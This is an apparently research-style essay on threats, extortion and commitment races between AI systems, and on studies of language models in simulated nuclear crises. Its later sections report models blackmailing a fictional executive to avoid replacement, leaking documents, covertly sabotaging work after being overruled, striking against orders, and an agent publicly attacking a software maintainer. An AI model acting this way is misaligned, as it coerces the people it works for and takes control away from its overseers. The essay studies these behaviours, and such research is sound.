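| 2 | 17% | 83% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 80% | 20% |

If carrying out a threat would leave the threatener much worse off, the threat makes sense only against a target that will almost certainly yield, so a sensible threatener seldom has to carry it out. Threats that would do the threatener little harm are worth trying on almost any target. We should therefore expect most of the threats that are carried out to be of this second kind, at least where threateners understand their own interests. The figures in the last column are upper limits, because such threats will usually succeed against a timid target.

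The harm to B affects the inequality only by changing p. Schelling argued that a threat can be too large to deter only if its size makes it hard to believe, since a threat that succeeds is never carried out. This is reassuring only when p is close to 1. Suppose A could threaten ten times as much harm at the same cost to itself, and that this raised B's chance of yielding from 20% to 30%. A would gain from making the larger threat, but the expected harm from carrying it out would rise from 0.8 × 50 = 40 to 0.7 × 500 = 350.

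Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives rules of thumb for when extortion works. Suppose Alice and Bob each own $10,000. For $500, Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has. She demands $1,000 from Bob not to press it. The threat is profitable on average if Bob is more than 33% likely to yield. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, that threshold would rise to 83%. Baumann adds that extortion probably works only if carrying out the threat hurts the victim more than the threatener, so Alice's threat would be unconvincing if pressing the button also destroyed all her own money.

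Schelling rejected that condition. A driver in a new car can threaten to smash into an old one, and the old car's owner will give way if the threat is believable. Schelling seems right about a threatener who has already made a binding commitment, because the victim then has only its own losses to consider. But a threatener who would lose a lot by carrying out the threat will find it harder to commit and will suffer more if the threat fails, so Baumann's rule may still be a fair guide to which threats people make.

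### Why a threatener would go through with it

Once B has refused, punishing B can no longer change its answer. Schelling noted that both sides then have an interest in undoing A's commitment, but may be unable to agree on how, because each way of undoing it leads to a different outcome and they prefer different ones. Whatever made the threat believable can also make it hard to withdraw. If A handed the decision to a program with no override, for example, the program will destroy the records.

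A threatener who is not bound to carry out a threat may still do so to build a reputation. Suppose A plans to make the same demand of 20 other firms, and each would be 5 percentage points more likely to yield after seeing A punish B. Each extra success brings A 10 and saves it the 2 that punishment would cost, so punishing B is worth 20 × 0.05 × 12 = 12 to A and costs it 2. Punishment can also make B itself more likely to yield later, if the two expect to meet again. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann also considers the target's reputation, since a target that gives in invites more threats.

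Some threateners carry out a threat because they want to hurt whoever refused them. *Credible Threats* (2025) criticises earlier economic models for assuming that threateners can commit to their threats, and explains this ability by anger. People whose plans are blocked become frustrated, and may then punish whoever blocked them even if doing so harms themselves. Anyone who can foresee this anger has a reason to believe the threat. An AI system would need something that played the same role as anger, and it is unclear whether training would produce it.

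This explains why threateners punish a refusal, but not why they threaten a target who will refuse. Some take a gamble because the target is likely to give in. Others misjudge the target's resolve, which is the kind of private information that causes wars. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that two AI systems could start with different assumptions about each other, so that one thinks its threat is obviously serious while the other thinks it is obviously a bluff.

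### Racing to commit first

Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. A buyer there who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets the house at that price, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". Whoever commits first sets the price. If the two bargain by post and a letter binds its writer on signature, their letters may cross, leaving them committed to different prices and preventing a sale. Being unreachable can even help a bargainer, because news of the other side's commitment will not arrive in time to stop them from making their own.

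Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that AI systems might be in much the same position. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how a situation came about, which Kokotajlo describes as both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to believable threats, even malicious ones, unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do.

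An agent can in effect commit "first" even if the other side committed earlier in time. It gives way to the commitments it knows about when it chooses, so it can avoid giving way by choosing before it has learned much. Thinking longer would help it avoid a foolish commitment, but might also lead it to discover that the other side has already committed. Both would be better off if both thought longer, but each has a reason to stop early.

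In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs each decide to punish bullies severely, but use different theories of what demands are fair. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of electricity, and B cannot use more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 67 and B 33, which is two thirds of what each could use. If A has committed to fighting anyone who offers it less than 67, and B has committed to fighting anyone who offers it less than 50, they go to war, even though both meant only to resist bullying.

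Simple learning systems have run into milder versions of this problem. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk trained agents with a method called LOLA, then paired agents from separate training runs. The pairs did well in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. However, in a game where two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers, they often reached outcomes that were worse for both agents than other available outcomes, because they had learned different ways to cooperate.

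People rarely make devastating commitments, but Kokotajlo gave two reasons why AI systems might be worse. An AI could make a permanent commitment by altering its own code, and victims might find some AI systems harder to retaliate against than humans. He was not certain that the problem was a big one, and did not claim that disaster was the default outcome.

Nobody has a settled solution to commitment races. One proposal would make commitments binding only after a fixed delay, during which the parties could see one another's commitments and withdraw their own, but the delay might create new races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) suggested that a superintelligence could escape such a race by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within a week, a correction acknowledged a potentially fatal flaw and left only the narrower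 hope that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

### Refusing to be threatened

A more ambitious reply is that sufficiently capable agents would avoid such races by refusing to reward anyone who threatened them. If A knows that B never yields, then p is 0, and A loses 2 on every threat and gains nothing. A therefore has no reason to threaten B, and B never suffers for refusing.

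Under causal decision theory, the standard view, B should compare the effects of its available acts. Once a committed threat has arrived, paying 10 is better than losing 50, so B pays. A makes the threat because it can foresee this. Under updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning what situation it was in. Under logical decision theory, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has championed, an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure appears, including in other agents' predictions of it. Under either of these last two theories, B should refuse if being disposed to refuse is what keeps A from making the threat.

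Ordinary institutions use the same idea. Schelling's examples include time locks on bank vaults and lorries with signs saying that the driver cannot control the alarm. Some governments announce that they never pay for hostages. A commenter on *Semi open thread blackmail* inferred that anyone who threatens such a government must have very little to lose by carrying out the threat, which also follows from the inequality.

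The argument works well against a threatener that can read B's policy and has not yet committed itself, but it is weaker in other cases. Suppose a share s of potential threateners will threaten B whatever its policy, and all potential threateners will do so if B always pays. B then loses 10 per potential threatener if it always pays and an average of 50 × s if it always refuses, so refusing is better only if s is below 20%. If the threatened harm were 5,000 instead of 50, refusing would be better only if s were below 0.2%. B therefore has to be more confident that refusing will deter nearly everyone when the threatened harm is greater.

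Refusal might not deter threateners who committed before they knew anything about B. Samin argues in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* that B should respond the same way no matter when the threatener committed, because otherwise it will encourage others to commit early. A reader raised the example of a boulder rolling towards a car. Any sane driver swerves, so agents have an incentive to make themselves resemble boulders. Samin answered that drivers should swerve for natural boulders but not for those that somebody set rolling to make people swerve. B would then need to know how each boulder started rolling.

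A researcher from the Center on Long-Term Risk raised a deeper objection in response to Samin's essay. The target wants to commit to refusing no matter what the threatener does, so that threateners will adapt to its policy. For the same reason, the threatener wants to commit to threatening no matter what the target does. Nothing in the structure of the problem determines which of them should adapt. Targets might gain an advantage by cooperating with one another, but the researcher thought that other asymmetries could favour threateners.

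A policy of refusal can also fail if the threatener doubts it. Suppose B will never yield, but A thinks there is a 20% chance that B will. With D = 10 and C = 2, the threat looks profitable to A, so A makes it, B refuses, and A destroys the records. If A lost only 0.1 by carrying out the threat, a 1% chance of B yielding would be enough. Schelling advised targets to show their obstinacy before the threatener commits, because showing it afterwards only makes the disaster certain.

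Other threateners may know that some targets refuse but not try to find out which. If A makes the same demand of many firms without studying any of them, and a quarter of them yield, A earns 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1 per firm. B's policy of refusing doesn't protect it from the threat, because A doesn't check for such a policy first. A refusal policy also requires B to see what the other side has done. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studied a responder who gets only an imperfect signal of how much a claimant has taken. Some conflict occurs even when both know each other's preferences, and noisier signals lead to more of it. If the two meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when the claimant also sees the signal, but deterrence may be impossible when only the responder sees it.

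Yudkowsky accepts some of these limits. In *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, written before the 2024 US election, he says that threatening an agent that is bad at decision theory can make sense, and that nobody has yet derived the recommended way of bargaining from first principles. Refusing to give in to threats is probably good policy for an AI system whose opponents can verify that it will refuse, but this does not prove that capable AI systems will never carry out threats against one another.

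### Refusing only some of the time

If two sides honestly disagree about what is fair, refusing every offer that seems unfair can leave both without a deal. Yudkowsky's alternative is to accept such offers just rarely enough that the other side doesn't gain by making them. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split 100 and the other accepts or rejects, with neither getting anything after a rejection. Suppose the responder thinks 50 is fair and the proposer offers 40, keeping 60. The responder should accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average, so the unfair offer brings no gain, but the two still reach a deal most of the time.

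| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Always accepts | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 83% | 33 |
| 30 | 70 | 71% | 21 |
| 10 | 90 | 56% | 6 |

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which Samin dates to 2013, allowed unfair bargains as long as the other side did worse from them than from a fair one. *Cooperative Oracles* gave a mathematical version in which each player has a set of outcomes it regards as fair. The idea of accepting unfair offers at random came later. A reader of Samin's essay independently proposed accepting an offer of 40% with a probability of 40%. That also makes a 50–50 offer the most profitable one, but it loses far more deals than necessary. The aim is to remove the profit from unfair offers without doing further damage. *Probabilistic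 Negotiation*, which quotes Yudkowsky's account, stresses that the rule is not retaliation.

Samin extends the rule to threats. Let X be what the other side gets if B gives in, F what it would get from a fair deal, and L what it loses if B refuses. Giving in does not reward it as long as B does so with a probability below

(F + L)/(X + L).

In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver gets 2 from the fair outcome and −100 from a crash, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5. B can therefore swerve up to 102/105 of the time, or about 97%, against a driver who commits to going straight, and that driver still does worse than by cooperating. In pure extortion, the threatener is entitled to nothing, so F is 0 and the limit is C/(C + D), the same threshold as before.

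The formula's result is encouraging for wars that would ruin both sides. If A's unfair demand for 60 instead of 50 risked a war in which A would lose 1,000, B would need to refuse only about 1% of the time, though each such demand would still carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. The result is worse when A loses little by carrying out its threat. If A would lose only 0.1, B has to refuse more than 99% of the time, so if A threatens anyway, it will almost always end up doing the harm.

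Further offers also cause problems. A proposer might offer 10, knowing that the responder will accept with a probability of about 5/9, and then offer 50 if the responder rejects. This earns the proposer about 72 on average. Samin suggests rejecting every offer until the other side will not improve it, and applying the rule only to the last one. But the other side may have a good reason to improve its offer, such as new information about what the deal is worth, and the responder often cannot tell whether it does. The responder also has to know the other side's gains and losses to work out the right probability. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about them to refuse.

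### Fair shares and the baseline problem

The rule doesn't define a fair share, and some well-known definitions of fairness reward threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses one called the CoCo value. It splits the largest total the players could achieve into equal shares, then adjusts the shares according to who would come out ahead if each player tried to maximise their own payoff minus the other's. In Baumann's example, Alice would win that contest by pressing the button, which would leave her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. The CoCo value therefore moves half of that lead, $4,750, from Bob to Alice, so she gets $14,750 and he gets $5,250 without her pressing the button.

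The same series of posts then proposed the ROSE value, under which adding such destructive buttons to a game doesn't change the players' shares, so Alice and Bob would keep $10,000 each. The proposal still had trouble with conditional threats, and when a game has several ROSE solutions, the players could disagree about which to use. One reader pointed out that a baker who has already baked a loaf, and can only sell it to Alice or bin it, would get only one cent for it. The reader suggested that the baker agree a price before buying the ingredients. An AI system that ignored every power to destroy might also ignore legitimate reasons for asking a price.

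An agent that resists threats but accepts trades also needs a baseline for telling them apart. Baumann points out that extortion and trade have the same payoff structure once a threat has been made, since both sides gain if the target complies and the threatener does not carry out the threat. Yudkowsky proposes comparing a demand with what the two parties would do if they had never heard of each other. By this test, a voting bloc is making a threat if its members back the candidate they like less purely to punish the one they like more. Yudkowsky concedes that the concept is not yet solid. The test would be hard to apply to two AI systems whose developers built each in response to the other.

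A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggested that people call something blackmail when there is already an obvious point of agreement and one party threatens to make the other worse off than that agreement would. In everyday life, the obvious agreement is usually to leave each other alone, but it can change.

Some demands are clearly not extortion. A bank that threatens to repossess a house if the mortgage goes unpaid would rather take the house than get nothing, so a borrower who refuses to pay to avoid rewarding threats will lose the house. Criminal law is harder to classify because imprisoning a thief costs the state money, and the state does it partly to deter others. Samin thinks that punishment threatened purely to deter would not work on smarter agents. A reader objected that the state would still have an interest in following through.

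Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat rather than a warning, because retaliation cannot undo the attack. Yet Samin thinks it important that a nuclear power be openly ready to answer a nuclear strike with another. An AI system that refused every threat would have to ignore deterrence, and might attack a rival that was fully prepared to retaliate. A system that gave in only to justified threats would need to agree with its rival about which threats are justified. If they disagreed and both always refused, the dispute would end in conflict every time. Refusing only sometimes would make conflict less likely, by an amount that depends on how much the other side stands to lose.

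## How today's AI models threaten, escalate and give in

The arguments so far concern idealised bargainers. Researchers have also put language models into simulated crises and recorded what they do. These experiments show how particular models respond to particular prompts, which matters because defence ministries are already exploring such models as advisers. The experiments are weaker evidence about future systems that have something to lose and can make binding commitments.

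### An early wargame

In an early experiment of this kind, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024) had eight copies of a model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each, and told the models that their actions would have real consequences.

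No model significantly de-escalated in any scenario. Even when the simulation began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score for hostile actions rose from about 10 to 26, and every model built up its armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 launched an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per simulation in the scenario without an initial conflict. These strikes made up only 0.2% of its actions because the eight countries took hundreds of actions in each run.

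Rivera and colleagues also tried a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and it justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Such training apparently made a large difference. All five models are now long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues presented the simulation as a proof of concept.

### Nuclear crises between rival models

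In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

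In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The only exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to nuclear threats, but Payne reports the same figure for actual use. In 76% of games, the escalation reached threats of strategic strikes, which target the enemy's homeland.

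| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but random accidents built into the simulation twice turned one of its lesser nuclear attacks or threats into all-out war.

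The models often did something other than what they had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with nearly three quarters for the other two. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but 70% of its moves in the middle of the scale were more aggressive than announced. Payne describes this as building trust and then exploiting it. However, neither side saw the other's announcement until the turn was over, so an announcement could affect a model's reputation but could not warn the opponent about the move it described.

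Threats seldom made anyone back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, and after only 18% of actual nuclear uses. The few threats that worked came from sides that had already shown they would follow through, which is consistent with the argument about reputation. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Payne says threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, but we can't tell how much of the escalation the threats caused without knowing what the opponents would have done if they hadn't been threatened.

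GPT-5.2 came closest to giving in. In games without a deadline, it signalled restraint and held back even as it slowly lost ground. Its opponents pushed harder because they treated those signals as credible. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, which rewards answers that people rate highly, taught the model to hold back until defeat looks certain, but could not examine the training to check this.

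Some of Payne's conclusions rest on very few games. One is that credible threats can speed up a conflict. The evidence is a game between two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible and finished in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible and played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne accepts that 21 games cannot give statistical confidence in every finding.

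### How much the rules explain

In Fearon's model of war, fighting destroys value, so there is usually a deal that both sides prefer. Payne's game offered much less to bargain over. A side gained territory by acting more aggressively than its opponent, and one side's gain was the other's loss. A large enough lead won the game. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. A model that never conceded under these rules may have been playing sensibly, so its behaviour doesn't show that it would reject a deal that was good for both sides.

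The scenarios also encouraged aggression. Some told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, so it is unsurprising that the models talked about acting before it was too late. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the accident rule, which let accidents make an action more aggressive but never milder. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

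*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small wargame that turned out differently from Payne's. Two AI players controlled nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, and they did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that much of the escalation in earlier studies came from the goals researchers had assigned. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, so they could not say which difference from Payne's game mattered.

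Another possible cause is the text the models were trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than ending a war or tolerating defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text would learn mostly from the exaggeration. Panda and Reddie think that researchers can learn about models from games between them, but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

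### The same models in different tests

A model's willingness to use nuclear weapons varies widely between tests. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a game where only their own side had nuclear weapons and nobody could retaliate. The prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. Touchent ran each version of the game 30 times. In one version, the model's side was certain to win without launching. When asked in English, GPT-5.2 and three other models still launched every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

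The strategic situation was the same throughout, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of these runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, the rate rose to 93%. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, it was 37%.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, written by experts in international relations. Each model answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. Almost all of these choices were threats, and no model chose nuclear use more than 1.9% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea.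 The models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of questions.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in all of Payne's games with a deadline and launched them needlessly in all 30 of Touchent's English runs, but it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in no more than 23% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. None of these figures is a reliable measure of the model's general tendency to escalate, and they are even less reliable for predicting a successor's behaviour.

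This unpredictability could make conflict more likely. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), if two countries signed an arms control agreement but relied on AI advice, neither could verify that the other's models would not escalate. The paper also cites a 2025 study of 12 models in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic actions and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

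### Blackmailing a fictional executive

The best-known evidence on extortion comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. Anthropic put each of 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the company was also abandoning a goal the model had instructions to pursue. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model, and the table gives results for eight of the 16.

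| Model | Blackmail rate with a conflict over goals and a planned replacement | Rate with a planned replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When there was neither a replacement nor a conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

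This is extortion in the strict sense, because the model had no reason to expose the affair except to pressure the executive. An AI that expects to be deleted within hours has little to lose by carrying out its threat, so making one can look worthwhile even if the executive will probably refuse. But Anthropic measured only whether the models made threats, so we don't know how many would have carried them out. In a few runs, models gave up their leverage by exposing the affair without bargaining first. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once wrote to the executive's wife, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company.

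The high rates come from a scenario that Anthropic's researchers refined until the company's own models misbehaved. It made blackmail look like the only way for the model to protect its goals, so the rates don't show that these models often blackmailed people in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no such case at the time. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

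The models may also have guessed that the situation was a test. Anthropic ran another version 500 times, asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested before it acted. When the model wrote that the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive 55% of the time, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but the gap makes it hard to argue that the blackmail was only play-acting.

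### Newer models

Recent models from some companies have almost stopped blackmailing in this test. *From 8B to Frontier*, a paper by outside researchers, tested 22 models on versions of it, with 100 runs for each condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed the executive in at most 1% of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% of runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 94% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%.

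A model that rarely resorts to blackmail may still behave badly in other tests. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed the executive but leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs of a related test. Instructions affected some models much more than others. Telling the model not to endanger human safety cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's blackmail rate from 95% to 10%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell only to 64%.

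Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the company's own version of the test, heise online reports in *Anthropic finds answer*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original behaviour to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with little practice in using tools or acting independently. When given a dramatic story about an AI and its replacement, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction.

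Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including the blackmail test, fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced the rate to about 3%. They got an equally good result with a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma.

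Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, so their low scores are weak evidence that they would behave well in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Later Claude models did not train on such dilemmas, so their scores are more reassuring. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the blackmail scenario as a test, and a commenter on *From 8B to Frontier* suggested that this might explain its perfect record.

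Models can also resist their overseers without threatening them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory where the model had objected to an experiment and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs combined, though many of them openly interfered without permission. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they developed the scenario by testing it on some of them, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

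### Bargaining between agents

Both sides of a negotiation may soon be AI agents. Payne summarises a 2025 tournament in which he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models make nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even among hostile players, where they did very badly. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Payne sees similar tendencies in the nuclear games, although those used later models.

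These differences matter for bargaining between firms or states that use different models, because a model that yields readily invites demands from one that tests for weakness. However, a Prisoner's Dilemma contains no explicit threats. It can show whether a model punishes bad behaviour, but not whether it would pay an extorter or reject an unfair split.

In Payne's nuclear games, models could make threats but could not bind themselves to carrying them out. A model could announce an attack and then do something else, and its opponents had seen this happen, so it is unsurprising that most threats failed. If more capable systems could prove their commitment, their threats might succeed more often, but they might also have to carry out more of them. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger, because none of them let the models make real commitments or gave them anything of their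 own to lose.

In at least one documented case outside a laboratory, an AI agent attempted coercion. Lynch and colleagues describe how an agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. The agent was running on OpenClaw, a program that gives a model broad permission to act on its own. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a reversal. This was not strictly a threat, because the agent did the harm first instead of threatening it, but the purpose was the same. We cannot judge from one incident how common such behaviour is.

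The volunteer could reject the code but had no authority over the agent that wrote it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect this problem to grow as companies' agents deal more often with agents from outside the company. Some failures will arise from the interaction between agents, and no single organisation's safeguards can address them.

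## How conflict among AI-armed actors could cause extinction

About 8 billion people are alive today, so a war that killed 99% of them would leave about 80 million survivors. Discussions of AI risk often group such a war with extinction. For example, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it could kill 100 million people, a little over 1% of humanity. To cause extinction, a war that followed a failed bargain would have to kill people everywhere, including on remote islands and in shelters, or leave the survivors unable to survive for long, either by ruining the air, water and farmland or by leaving in charge an AI that did not aim to keep people alive. The war might be between states, between AI systems, or between AI systems and humanity.

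### War between states over a decisive lead

Suppose the United States is about to build AI that can do the work of its best weapons designers, hackers and military planners, and China is a year behind. Chinese leaders might fear a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose one's will on every other country indefinitely. As in Fearon's model of shifting power, the side that is falling behind has a reason to attack while it still can. Extinction would follow only if all of these were true:

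- China's leaders believe that the American lead will be decisive and that it is close.
- They doubt any American promise not to use it against them.
- They expect an attack to stop the project at a price they can accept.
- The war spreads until it kills everyone, or leads to something else that does.

A lead in AI is decisive against a nuclear power only if it reduces the harm from retaliation to a level the attacker would accept. AI might do this by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence nearly perfect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears of such advances, but also reports Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart them. Even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum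 add that a small lead may not be enough. An AI at level 30 on some scale of ability might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and a rival could close the gap by stealing the leading model. However, even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make China's leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

American promises not to dominate rivals would be hard to believe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain that the penalty for breaking such a promise would have to exceed everything the United States could gain by breaking it. If AI made the country vastly richer, a penalty that looks enormous now might seem trivial. Its leaders' intentions could also change once they had so much power, or new leaders could take over. But Patell and Guest think reassurance could still work, because China's leaders would need only enough confidence to make waiting look better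 than war. One option they suggest is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how an AI behaves.

Past cases suggest that the likely consequences of an attack strongly affect whether states strike first. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. While the Soviet Union was developing its bomb, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured striking first. According to the forum post *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, American leaders held back because the consequences would have been extreme. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Rendall and colleagues, drawing on Burdette and Demelash, find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed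 rival over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

So far, the two governments have stopped short of an all-out race. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to try.

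The arguments that preventive war is a danger mostly show that such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people. The claim that a nuclear war would leave no survivors needs a separate argument. An engineered virus might reach people whom missiles would not, and AI could make one easier to invent, but a state that released it would probably kill its own citizens too. War between states therefore seems much more likely to kill an enormous number of people than to cause extinction, unless it also leads those states to lose control of their AI.

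### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using states' fear of a rival's lead in AI to keep the peace. They called the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Any state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect others to sabotage its project, so none would try. Rivals might start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers promise to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM relies on stopping a rival before it succeeds. In Schelling's terms, this is closer to a warning than a threat, because a state that feared domination would have its own reason to sabotage the project.

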